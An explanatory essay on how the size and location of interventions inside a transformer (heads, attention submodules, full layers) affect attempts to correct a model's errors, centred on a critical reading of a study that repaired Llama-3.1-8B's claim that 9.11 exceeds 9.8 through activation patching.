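# Does the size of an intervention decide whether a language model can be repaired? Heads, submodules and full layers

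## The parts of a transformer and what it means to repair one

A large language model is a neural network that takes text, cut into short units called tokens, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and in the simplest setting the model outputs the token with the highest one. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Engineers specify the design and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights and leaves no record of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the weights do by examining and changing the network's internal computations.

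Some models make systematic mistakes. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, has output the false statement that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Researchers can try to correct such a fault by intervening inside the network, and they must choose how much of it one intervention changes, which is called the intervention's granularity. Granularity ranges from a single number to the entire state of the network at some depth, and what each size can achieve depends on how the parts fit together.

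### One layer, written out

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains two submodules, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of them adds its output to the stream. Write x_(l-1) for the stream as it enters layer l, a_l for the attention output and m_l for the MLP output. Then:

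x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

a_l = a_(l,1) + a_(l,2) + … + a_(l,H)

The second line splits the attention output across the layer's H attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head has an attention pattern, the weights that determine which positions it reads, and an attention output, the vector it writes. Two heads can have the same pattern but write quite different vectors. The MLP works on each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

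The MLP takes x_(l-1) + a_l as its input, so a change to the attention output also changes what that layer's MLP and all later layers compute. The equation omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each submodule. Barez and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for a fixed input, most of the operation folds into neighbouring weights and the rest is multiplication by one number. But an intervention that greatly increases the stream's norm changes that number, which alters the relative weight of components that the intervention did not directly change.

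Applying the equation over and over gives x_l as the initial token embedding plus everything that all layers up to l have written. This gives the scale of sizes a peculiar top end, visible in the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Unit | Number in the model | What one intervention changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | One number inside an MLP |
| Attention head | 1,024 | One term in the sum a_l |
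| Submodule | 64 | All of a_l, or all of m_l |
| Full layer | 32 | x_l, including what every earlier layer wrote |

Researchers also intervene on directions, which are weighted combinations of many dimensions of a vector. There are infinitely many directions, and each is a small target, like a single neuron.

Going from a submodule to a full layer enlarges the intervention much more than the drop from 64 submodules to 32 layers suggests. At layer 10, the residual stream is a sum of 21 terms: the embedding, ten attention outputs and ten MLP outputs. Full-layer replacement overwrites all of them, so copying x_l at every position from another run reproduces that run's answer. Replacing only the layer's own a_l and m_l leaves x_(l-1) unchanged, so it is a much milder intervention.

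### Activation patching, step by step

Activations are the values the network computes for a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same across inputs. Activation patching copies chosen activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the standard procedure. As an invented example, suppose a model correctly completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" but, because of some fault, completes "This Colosseum is in" with "Paris".

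1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save its activations. This is the donor run. "Rome" scores 14 and "Paris" 11, so the logit difference (right answer minus wrong answer) is +3.
2. Run the model on "This Colosseum is in" without touching anything. This is the recipient run. "Rome" scores 11 and "Paris" 13, a logit difference of −2.
3. Run the recipient prompt again, but at one layer overwrite a chosen component, say the whole attention output a_l, with the value saved from the donor run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
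4. Measure the logit difference again. If it is now +1, the answer has flipped to "Rome", and the patch has recovered (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6 of the gap between the two runs.

If a researcher then patches a single head of the same layer, the logit difference might be −1.5, and the answer would still be "Paris". A researcher who counts only answers will record that the head did nothing, though it closed a tenth of the gap. The answer changes only when the logit difference crosses a threshold, so comparisons between sizes of intervention can be badly wrong if researchers record only whether it was crossed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) confirmed by experiment that the choice of measure, and of the method for producing the contrasting run, can change the result.

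The choice of donor prompt also determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that deal with the language of the prompt. A component that does the same thing in both runs will not show up, however much the task depends on it.

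Copying can go in either direction. Putting correct activations into a faulty run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, and putting faulty activations into a correct run tests whether the correct ones were necessary. The two tests can disagree. For example, if a later component works only when both A and B are right, correcting A alone in the faulty run doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong, but spoiling A alone in the correct run breaks it. If either A or B is enough, correcting A alone restores the answer and spoiling A alone leaves it intact.

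In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) applied patching to four models, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 45 sets of short Python functions whose versions differ in one or two places, such as a comment reading "odd" above code that tests for even numbers. All versions in a set have the same number of tokens, so positions line up. They then copied the residual stream at one layer and position between versions, in both directions. At the changed words, the best layer recovered a median of 1.01 of the gap, typically around layer 2. At the final position the median was 1.00, around layers 23 to 26. In the middle layers, a handful of tokens between these positions carried about half the effect. A patch's effect therefore depends on depth as well as size, since a full-layer vector at one position can carry nearly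 the whole difference at one layer and little of it at another.

### Ablation, steering and weight editing

In ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, instead of to a donor's value, and looks at what breaks. This needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the component carries, relevant or not. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) add in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, that zero is not a neutral value. A component's ordinary output may be far from zero, in which case later layers receive an input unlike any they normally process.

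Steering adds a direction to an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write it as z + αv, where z is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. Researchers often obtain v by taking the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Once they have v, they don't need a donor run for each new input. But Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that in two cases where steering worked, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in the activation. When scaled down to a natural size, the same steering did almost nothing.

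Patching, ablation and steering all act on activations while the model runs. Weight editing changes the weights themselves, so its effect persists for every later input. An edit can target the weights of one neuron, a single matrix, a head, a whole MLP or an entire layer. Steering can also guide weight edits. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes a procedure that uses a steering vector to diagnose which components carry a behaviour, then converts the vector into weight edits on those components, because steering the whole residual stream can interfere with unrelated features.

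### What a changed answer shows

If one of these interventions makes a wrong answer right, the component can affect the answer. That alone doesn't show that the component normally produces the answer, or that the model has been repaired. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch identifies one place where intervening is enough to change the output, and that intervening elsewhere may work just as well.

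*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) measures the difference between what a feature can affect and what it normally produces. It studies a published feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B associated with names the model has no information about. Steering with this feature raised the share of questions on which the model gave no substantive answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high value within its natural range raised that share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Steering had pushed the feature to values it never took on unedited inputs.

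Che and Li also tested a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separates known from unknown names. When they copied its value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one, this transferred 0.89 of the natural difference in how often the model abstained. The reverse copy removed only 0.07. The direction therefore looks like the mechanism in the first test but almost irrelevant in the second. They caution that later components may compensate for the removal, so 0.07 could understate the direction's effect.

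Small interventions risk changing the answer through a pathway that the model was not using, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described. This can happen when a direction combines a part that differs between the two runs but has no connection to the output with a part that is connected to the output but normally stays dormant. Patching along that direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second. One such direction inside an MLP cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP raised it by 8%, according to figures cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Other researchers have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Even so, when patching part of a component has a much larger effect than patching all of it, the intervention is the first thing to suspect.

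A change to a model is a repair if it corrects the failure on unseen cases, doesn't break cases the model already got right, and doesn't need a correct run to copy from. In the invented example, raising the score of "Rome" everywhere would fix the faulty prompt, but it would also break "The Louvre is in" and wouldn't fix a similar fault about the Parthenon. Activation patching always fails the last condition because it takes the right answer from a run in which the model already had it, and a user who has that run doesn't need the patch. Patching can suggest where to try a fixed vector or a weight edit, which researchers then have to test separately.

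Passing that test would still not locate the fault. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that optimal edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit at the suspected site is therefore little evidence that the fault is there until someone has tried a matched control, which applies the same intervention, at equal size and strength, to a random or wrong target. Conversely, Barez and colleagues stress that a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

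### The case for small units and the case for large ones

Mueller and colleagues organise the field by its units of analysis, which they call mediators because these units stand between the input and the output. Their criteria for a good mediator include generality (it covers the widest range of data), selectivity (it affects the phenomenon of interest and little else) and sparsity (it uses as little of the network as possible). Generality and selectivity correspond closely to the first two conditions for a repair. Sparsity matters because retraining every weight can easily change a behaviour but risks side effects elsewhere. Between two units that perform equally well, Mueller and colleagues prefer the sparser, more general one.

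Full layers and submodules form the survey's coarse class. They are few enough that even a slow method can try them all, and they cover a broad range of information. But they are not very selective, so knowing that a layer contains a concept does not show how to change that concept without disturbing others. Neurons and heads are finer, and researchers can still list them all, but most serve several unrelated functions. When one head changes, others may also compensate. Directions are the most selective and the easiest to interpret. But nobody can search them all, and the optimisation that finds them may pick up something the model does not use.

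The recommended size depends on the goal. For explaining how a model performs a task, Mueller and colleagues favour fine units and consider layers and submodules generally too coarse. For locating or editing a behaviour, they think neurons, heads or even full layers may be enough. For weight editing, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend fine targets for specific facts and whole components for broad capabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and working down to smaller units, using coarse patches to narrow the search.

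Few studies compare sizes directly, and their results do not all favour the finer unit. Mueller and colleagues cite one study in which removing learned directions reduced bias much more effectively than removing neurons. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way of learning such directions without labelled examples. But on the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), their features were no better than plain neurons at isolating the variables a model computes with, and directions found with supervision did best. The 2026 survey lists a comparison of editing and steering across different types of unit as future work.

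## The claim that a whole attention submodule is the right size

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) is one of the few studies that compare intervention sizes directly. It reported that the 9.11 error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct persisted after full-layer replacement and after changes to single heads, but that transplanting the attention submodule of layer 10 removed it every time. Sandoval concluded from this that "intervention granularity determines success", an unusually strong general claim.

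### The failure and the search for a fix

Sandoval presented the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. In the Q&A format, "Q:" comes before the question and "A:" follows on a new line. The simple format only adds "Answer:" after the question. The chat format uses special markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. The model answered 9.11 in 100% of the Q&A runs, 95% of the chat runs and none of the simple runs.

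This fault is convenient to study because the model gets the comparison right in the simple format, so a researcher can use a simple run as the donor and a failing run as the recipient while keeping the question the same. Llama also receives the same number tokens in all three formats, so tokenisation can't be what makes it fail in one format and succeed in another, though it may make the mistake possible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes errors of this kind to tokenisation, which splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11" and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", after which the model wrongly compares the final tokens.

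Sandoval also asked other models the question. The error rate was 70% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, 25% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Gemma-2B. The version of Gemma-2B without instruction tuning failed 80% of the time. Rates of 25% and 5% can't come from the ten runs per model that Sandoval describes, so either the rates or the number of runs must be wrong. All the transplants used the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

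Sandoval tried several approaches that failed before finding one that corrected the answer. The logit lens, a technique that turns the residual stream at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, showed the correct and faulty runs visibly diverging at layer 25 of 32. Steering eight neurons that were more active in the faulty runs did not correct the answer. The transplant that did correct it acted on layer 10, which is 15 layers before the visible divergence. These results are compatible, because an early layer can move information that only much later layers turn into an answer. But the logit lens result doesn't point to layer 10, so the evidence for that layer comes entirely from the transplants.

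### The results by size

Sandoval scored each transplant by which number the model then called bigger.

| What the transplant covered | Share of answers corrected |
| --- | --- |
| Full layer | 0% |
| Attention submodule, layer 10 | 100% |
| Attention submodule, layer 9 or layer 11 | 0% |
| MLP alone | 0% |
| One attention head | 0% |
| Any eight even-numbered heads, layer 10 | 100% |
| Seven even-numbered heads, layer 10 | 0% |
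| All sixteen odd-numbered heads, layer 10 | 0% |

Sandoval also varied how much of the attention pattern the transplant replaced, in steps of ten percentage points. Replacing 50% or less never worked, and replacing 60% or more always did.

The transplant also worked in reverse. When Sandoval copied layer 10's attention from a failing run into a simple-format run, the model began to claim that 9.11 was bigger. This is better evidence than the correction alone, since one direction can easily work without the other. In *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a LessWrong post about models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, copying 17 heads from the original model made one fine-tuned model safe, but the reverse copy did not make the original unsafe. Sandoval's reverse result still needs a matched control. The question has only two possible answers, so a transplant that just disrupted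 the comparison could also produce the wrong one. Copying layer 10's attention from an unrelated prompt would show how often that happens.

Sandoval calls the forward result a "perfect repair". But like any activation patch, it needs a correct run to copy from, and here the user could just ask the question in the simple format. The transplant also worked on only four of five pairs of decimals, and Sandoval names 10.9 and 10.11 as a pair on which it failed.

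### The argument, premise by premise

Sandoval's reasoning from these results to the general principle runs roughly as follows:

1. Large transplants fail. Replacing a full layer corrects nothing.
2. Small interventions fail. Changing one head, or steering a few neurons, corrects nothing.
3. A transplant of intermediate size succeeds. Replacing the attention submodule of layer 10 always corrects the answer.
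4. Therefore the size of an intervention decides whether it succeeds.
5. Therefore apparent entanglement is often a matter of scope. Components that seem to serve the faulty and the correct behaviour inseparably contain a structure that an intervention of the right size can use.

Premises 1 to 3 are observations, but they concern a single kind of mistake in a single model. Sandoval acknowledges the limit of testing only one model and calls for broader validation. Small interventions can also have some effect on this fault, despite the zeros in the results. Sandoval mentions that the makers of Monitor, a tool for observing and steering neurons, had reduced the same error by 21%, far from a full correction, by turning down neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses.

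The step to premise 4 is a generalisation, and Sandoval's own results count against it. If size decided success, interventions of equal size should do equally well. The attention submodules of layers 9, 10 and 11 are the same size, but only the one in layer 10 works. The MLP is also a whole submodule, and transplanting it does nothing. Transplanting eight even-numbered heads works, but transplanting sixteen odd-numbered ones does not. A complete submodule isn't necessary either, since a quarter of its heads is enough. The results support only the weaker claim that, within one set of heads in one layer, changing more heads helps up to eight, and that going from the attention submodule to the full layer makes things worse.

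Premise 5 generalises from one fault to faults in general. Sandoval is more careful here, writing that "some bugs that appear intractable" may have solutions hidden in the model's substructure. The step still assumes, without saying so, that the transplant succeeds by separating the faulty behaviour from the correct one. But it could succeed without separating them. If a set of heads serves both behaviours, overwriting all of their activity with activity from a correct run would correct the answer however entangled the heads are, because everything they carried in the faulty run is gone. In an appendix, Sandoval calls the entanglement "irremediable", on the grounds that the faulty and correct runs share many of their internal features. A successful transplant does not refute that claim, but it would be refuted by a fixed change to the model that corrected the chat and Q&A formats and left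 the simple format alone.

### A more modest claim

A narrower version of the argument avoids most of these objections. An intervention of one size may correct a fault that an intervention of another size doesn't, so failures at one or two sizes are weak evidence that the fault can't be corrected. One sound example is enough to establish this, whether or not the size that works is a submodule. A researcher who had tried only full layers and single heads on the 9.11 error would have given up too early.

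Other work supports the narrower version. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies another task in which a model compares numbers, and tests interventions of two sizes at the same token position. Patching a single direction made the model generate the whole number that the patch implied. Patching the full residual vector from layer 13 mostly produced a different number that only began with the correct digit. This happened for only one of the two numbers that the researchers varied, so size was not the only thing that mattered. The smaller intervention also did better, which does not support the view that submodules are the right unit.

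In the same experiment, the full-vector patch looked successful when scored on the first generated token, but only because that token was the leading digit. Scoring the 9.11 error this way would also be misleading, since 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with the token "9". Sandoval avoided this problem by letting the model generate up to 50 tokens, but recorded only whether the answer was right. Measuring the logit difference between "8" and "11" after the decimal point would show whether the interventions that scored 0% nearly worked.

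*HydraHead* (2026) helps explain why the choice of unit can matter. It examines which heads a designer could replace with another attention mechanism in Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads each. In most layers, at least one pair of heads produces nearly orthogonal outputs. Some layers contain both heads that are critical for long inputs and heads that can be replaced with almost no loss in performance. Treating such a layer as one block will be wrong for some of its heads. This supports Sandoval's view that a submodule can hide useful structure, but it also gives a reason to prefer sets of heads to the submodule.

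### Separating size from place

The successful transplant differs from the unsuccessful ones in location as well as size. Suppose layer 10's attention moves information about the format to the tokens that later determine the answer. Copying it would then correct the error because of where it is in the model. Layer 9 would be too early, layer 11 too late, and the MLP would be the wrong kind of component because it moves nothing between positions. A single head would fail if the work is spread over several heads. This explanation fits nearly every row of the table without treating size as the deciding factor.

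The exception is the full-layer copy, which fails to correct the answer. At layer 10 it includes that layer's attention output, so it should work too. Sandoval argues that the two formats produce incompatible internal representations, so the larger transplant breaks the computation. Much of the case for an intermediate size depends on this failure, which is also the result that a fault in the copying procedure could most easily produce.

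The location of an intervention can change the outcome even when its size stays the same, as Abdelsalam and colleagues found when they patched vectors of the same size at different layers. To find out whether size or location matters for the 9.11 error, a researcher would have to try every size at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 1,120 transplants for each pair of prompts, one for every full layer, submodule and head. One graphics processor could do this easily because the prompts are so short. Size would be a good explanation if submodules did better than heads and full layers throughout the middle of the network, but location would be a better one if every transplant that worked involved layer 10.

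Eight even-numbered heads should also be compared with eight heads that mix odd and even numbers, and with eight heads from other layers. Otherwise, the number of heads and which heads are used change together.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used much of this design to study how language models count the letters in a word, another elementary task they often get wrong. It patched residual streams, attention blocks, MLP blocks and individual heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and mapped how far each patch restored the model's behaviour. It made separate maps for prompts in which the word, the letter or both had been changed. A similar map for the 9.11 error would show whether layer 10 stands out at every intervention size or only at one.

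### Patterns or outputs

It is also unclear what Sandoval transplanted. One list of specifications describes "attention pattern transplantation", which replaces the attention weights at layer 10. Another lists "attention output patching" as part of the code. A third passage describes capturing hidden-state activations from successful runs and substituting them into failing ones.

These are different experiments. Leaving out layer normalisation, what one head writes at position i is:

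o_i = W_O (A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_ii v_i)

Here v_j is the information the head can pick up from position j, A_ij is the weight it gives to that position, and W_O is a fixed matrix that converts the result into a vector for the residual stream. The weights A_ij make up the attention pattern, and o_i is the attention output. Transplanting the pattern replaces each A_ij with its value from the correct run but keeps the v_j of the failing run. Transplanting the output replaces o_i, so it brings in both the weights and the information from the correct run.

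If transplanting the attention pattern alone repairs the failing run, that run already contains the information it needs, and the heads are reading the wrong positions. This fairly specific diagnosis would suggest a repair that redirects the heads. If the transplant needs the output, the explanation is much less certain, because the correct run may be supplying information about the numbers, the format, or even which answer to give. In either case, Sandoval's statement that even-numbered heads "handle numerical comparison" doesn't follow. The transplant would show that where a head reads or what it writes matters, but not that the head does the comparing.

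Transplanting patterns has another problem, because attention weights refer to positions by number. Sandoval handled prompts of different lengths by patching only the positions they share, counted from the start. But the Q&A prompt begins with "Q:", so every token of the question comes later than in the simple prompt. A weight that pointed to the "8" of 9.8 in the simple run would point to an earlier token in the Q&A run. The chat prompt's opening markers cause the same problem. If Sandoval did transplant patterns this way, the heads were not attending to the same words as in the correct run, and the explanation that they now attend to the right places would be hard to maintain.

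### Which prompt was the correct one

The descriptions of the prompts also conflict. In the appendix on experimental set-up, Sandoval lists the chat format as the "bad" prompt, with a 100% failure rate. The "good" prompt, with a 100% success rate, is a question that begins with "Q:" and ends with "A:", which Sandoval calls the simple format. In the instructions for reproducing the study, Sandoval calls nearly the same text the Q&A format and says it should fail every time, while the simple format ends in "Answer:".

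The two texts differ slightly as printed, with a space before "A:" in the "good" prompt and a line break there in the failing one. A difference that small could change the answer of a model this sensitive to format, but a labelling mistake seems more likely. The chat prompt also appears in two versions, one with the marker that ends the user's turn and one without it. Its error rate is given as 95% in one place and 100% in another, although Sandoval had the model always choose its highest-scoring token, which should produce the same answer each time a prompt is run.

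The transplant result is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was the donor. If the model answered the donor prompt correctly, the labels are wrong but the experiment may be sound. If the donor was the Q&A prompt that fails every time, its activations came from a run with the same error, and a 100% correction rate would need a different explanation. Someone with access to the model could settle this quickly by running each prompt exactly as printed.

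The abstract links to the original code, which should show which prompts and which kind of transplant Sandoval used. But in the appendix, the addresses for a set of saved activations and an interactive demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". The study is still in its first version, submitted on 26 August 2025, and no one has published an independent replication.

### How the result was publicised

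Popular accounts simplified the finding and got parts of it wrong. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* credits the work with a "60% accuracy improvement", which the study does not report. On the prompts that failed every time, the transplant raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace before the answer changed. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Researchers Fix Llama-3.1-8B Reasoning Errors with 8 Even Attention Heads* has the same figure in its headline but not in the article. Neither page gives a date, so it isn't clear which made the mistake first.

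Sandoval overstates the method's efficiency. Since eight of layer 10's 32 heads are enough for the correction, Sandoval writes that using only those heads for numerical tasks would cut attention computation by 75%. But the other 24 heads were still running during the transplant, as was every head in the other 31 layers, and the method needs an additional run to copy from, so it takes more computation than an ordinary answer. To demonstrate a reduction in computation, Sandoval would have had to switch off the other 24 heads and show that the model could still compare numbers.

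NYU Tandon and Quantum Zeitgeist also write that interventions like this can correct errors "without affecting overall performance". Sandoval did not test the altered model's overall performance.

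## Why replacing a full layer should work, and how it can fail

When Sandoval transplanted whole layers, Llama output strings such as "://://php" instead of either number. If the donor and recipient prompts have the same number of tokens and the copy covers every position, the recipient run must give the donor's answer, so this can't happen.

### Why a complete copy reproduces the donor's answer

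The layers after layer l receive no information about the prompt except the residual stream that leaves layer l. Write F_l for everything the network does after that point and n for the number of tokens. The logits for the next token are then:

logits = F_l(x_(l,1), x_(l,2), …, x_(l,n))

F_l also depends on the weights, the position numbers and the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones, but these are the same in any two runs of equal length. If a researcher replaces all n vectors with the donor's, F_l has the same inputs as in the donor run, so it must return the same logits. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves this without approximation. It also proves that at the last layer, replacing the output at the final position alone is enough to reproduce the donor's next-token logits, since the model uses nothing else to score the next token.

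The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, or on whether the words at matching positions correspond. It applies to layer 10, to layer 25, and even before the first layer, where replacing every vector is the same as typing in the donor's prompt. A successful full-layer copy therefore can't show that a layer contains the cause of a fault. Full-layer copying is mainly useful for checking the code, because if the logits differ from the donor's by more than rounding error, the copy was incomplete.

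Sandoval's explanation, that the two formats have incompatible representations, can't account for the failure of a complete copy. The later layers would receive the same vectors that led to a sensible answer in the donor run. Incompatibility could cause the failure only if some of the recipient's own vectors remained, so the first step is to find out which ones did.

The proof covers only the next token. To write a longer answer, the model appends the token it chose and runs again, but the donor's prompt has no position matching the new token. Layers up to l process this token by attending to the recipient's activations, while later layers attend to the donor's. The two runs therefore mix from the second token on, unless the researcher also continues the donor run and copies each new vector from it.

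### The other meaning of replacing a layer

Replacing only what a layer itself writes is a different intervention, as is easy to see with D for values from the donor run and R for values from the recipient run:

| Intervention | Residual stream leaving layer l |
| --- | --- |
| Full-layer replacement | x_(l-1)^D + a_l^D + m_l^D |
| Replacing the layer's own outputs | x_(l-1)^R + a_l^D + m_l^D |
| Replacing the attention output | x_(l-1)^R + a_l^D + MLP(x_(l-1)^R + a_l^D) |

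In the second row, 19 of the 21 terms in the stream at layer 10 still come from the recipient run. In the third row, the MLP also receives a sum that occurred in neither run and computes a new output from it. The proof doesn't apply to either intervention, and both can fail even when the experiment is executed perfectly.

Sandoval's appendix describes copying hidden-state activations, which suggests that "full layer" refers to the first kind of replacement. The successful transplant was the third kind, because Sandoval replaced the attention output and let the MLP respond to it. Sandoval reports no results for the second kind, although it is the next size up from a single submodule.

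### Larger interventions can do worse than smaller ones

Suppose the recipient's logit difference is −2, the donor's is +3, and the gap of 5 is the sum of three fixed contributions: +4 from earlier layers, +4 from this layer's attention and −3 from its MLP. Copying only the attention output gives −2 + 4 = +2, so the answer is right. Copying both the attention and MLP outputs gives −2 + 4 − 3 = −1, so the answer is wrong. Copying the full layer's output also includes the earlier layers' contribution and gives +3, so the answer is right again. A larger intervention can therefore fail where a smaller one succeeds, but copying the full layer has to work.

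*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov and colleagues reports a stranger case in GPT-2 small. In both prompts, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". The prompts differ only in which name comes first. When the researchers copied the residual stream leaving layer 8 from one prompt's run to the other's, at the last position only, the model switched to "John" in 54.8% of cases, although it almost never prefers "John" on either prompt without the intervention. The copied vector contains a signal about which of the two name positions to avoid, and in the recipient prompt that position holds "Mary".

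Copying layer 8 at every position would bring back "Mary", because that is the donor's answer. Copying only a single direction within the vector had more effect than copying all of it, switching 74.8% of answers.

Patching part of a vector can change the output more than patching all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that the effects of patching a vector's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the donor and recipient differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole vector changes the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and copying along the perpendicular direction would change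 it by −0.207. The extra effect comes from changing the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs.

Methods that learn a direction by rewarding larger effects tend to find directions that change the output more than copying the entire vector does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction in the final vector moved the verdict on a film review about three times as far as copying the entire vector. Training the direction to match the natural effect instead removed most of the excess across the models tested. Partial copies can also overshoot without training. In Pythia-410m, copying the residual stream at just the adjective and the verb of a review produced about 120% of the effect of changing the whole input.

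Small interventions also don't predict large ones because components interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B. Patching A makes B recompute its output from A's new value, while patching B leaves A at its original value. Neither experiment shows what happens when both take new values independently, so both miss any interaction that appears only then.

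For an idealised linear connection, Kadu and colleagues consider every way the model's output could depend on the components through a polynomial of degree three or less. Patching the components one at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of the space of these polynomials undetermined when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. Interactions may still be small in practice. For one well-studied pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small, changing the first altered the effect of the second by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, but the researchers had to patch both heads together to find that out. Similarly, Sandoval's results of 100% for attention and 0% for the MLP don't determine what replacing both would do.

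### Which activation landed on which token

None of Sandoval's full-layer copies was complete, because the prompts differ in length and the copy covered only the positions they share. Under the splitting rule in PyTorch's documentation for Llama 3, the space before a number is a separate token and up to three digits stay together. *IGC* (2025), a paper on adding a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model groups digits from the left, so "11" is one token. By these rules, the simple prompt has 17 tokens and the Q&A prompt has 19, including the marker that starts every text.

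| Position | Donor activation (simple) | Recipient token (Q&A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | Which | Q |
| 2 | is | : |
| 3 | bigger | Which |
| 4 | : | is |
| 5 | space | bigger |
| 6 | 9 | : |
| 7 | . | space |
| 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | or | . |
| 10 | space | 8 |
| 11 | 9 | or |
| 12 | . | space |
| 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 14 | ? | . |
| 15 | Answer | 11 |
| 16 | : | ? and line break |
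| 17 | none | A |
| 18 | none | : |

Only the start marker lines up with its counterpart. For full-layer replacement, this shift matters less than the two positions left over at the end. The copy overwrites the recipient's vectors at positions 0 to 16, so the later layers receive the complete simple prompt followed by the recipient's last two tokens, "A" and ":". The model still computes the donor's answer at position 16, but it begins its reply from position 18, where the vector is the recipient's own.

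This explains why the output need not match the donor's, but not why it was gibberish. Patching by Abdelsalam and colleagues showed that in late layers, the vector at the last position already holds most of the answer. A copy at layer 25 that leaves out the last position should therefore mostly preserve the wrong answer. Sandoval instead got incoherent text there, and also reports it for full-layer copies at layers 4 to 15 and 20 to 30.

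The shift does more damage when only the attention output is copied, because the recipient's own streams stay in place. Layer 10's attention output at the donor's "8" goes into the stream of the recipient's first "9", and its output at "11" into that of the second "9". The last two positions receive nothing from the donor. If the experiment ran as described, the transplant can't have worked by delivering layer 10's output directly to the position that begins the reply. Later layers would have had to carry the change there from the question's tokens.

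The mismatch is larger when the chat prompt is the recipient. That prompt has 24 tokens when it includes the marker that closes the user's turn, and its question starts four positions later than the simple prompt's. The donor's final ":" lines up with the decimal point of 9.11, so the last seven tokens, beginning with "11", are not replaced.

An easy way to get an aligned pair is to put "Q:" in front of the simple prompt. This makes the prompt 19 tokens long and lines up its question with the one in the Q&A prompt, so the two prompts differ only in their endings. If Llama answers the new prompt correctly, it can serve as the donor. Copying a full layer should then give the donor's next-token logits at all 32 layers, and the attention transplant would put each output on the corresponding token. If Llama answers incorrectly, we would learn that adding "Q:" is enough to cause the error.

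### A conjecture about repeated replacement

A second fault could explain the gibberish better. Sandoval made the replacements during text generation with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the network produces an output. Text-generation software normally processes the prompt once, stores what later tokens need from it, and then runs only the newest token through the network. After the first step, the hook would receive a sequence of length 1.

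If the hook recalculates the overlap each time, it takes the smaller of 17 and 1 and copies only one position, the donor's start marker. Every newly generated token would then receive the start marker's activation. This is a conjecture, because Sandoval describes the hooks and the overlap rule but doesn't say whether the hook stays active after the prompt.

The start marker can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same in every prompt and contains nothing about the question. In a full-layer replacement, copying that activation over a new token's entire stream would also erase the identity of the token the model had just written. Later layers would receive the same vector at every step, which could easily lead to repetitive text. This doesn't fully explain why the outputs that Sandoval prints are gibberish from their first characters, since the first generated token comes from the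 prompt, before the repeated copying could begin. However, the printed strings may be excerpts.

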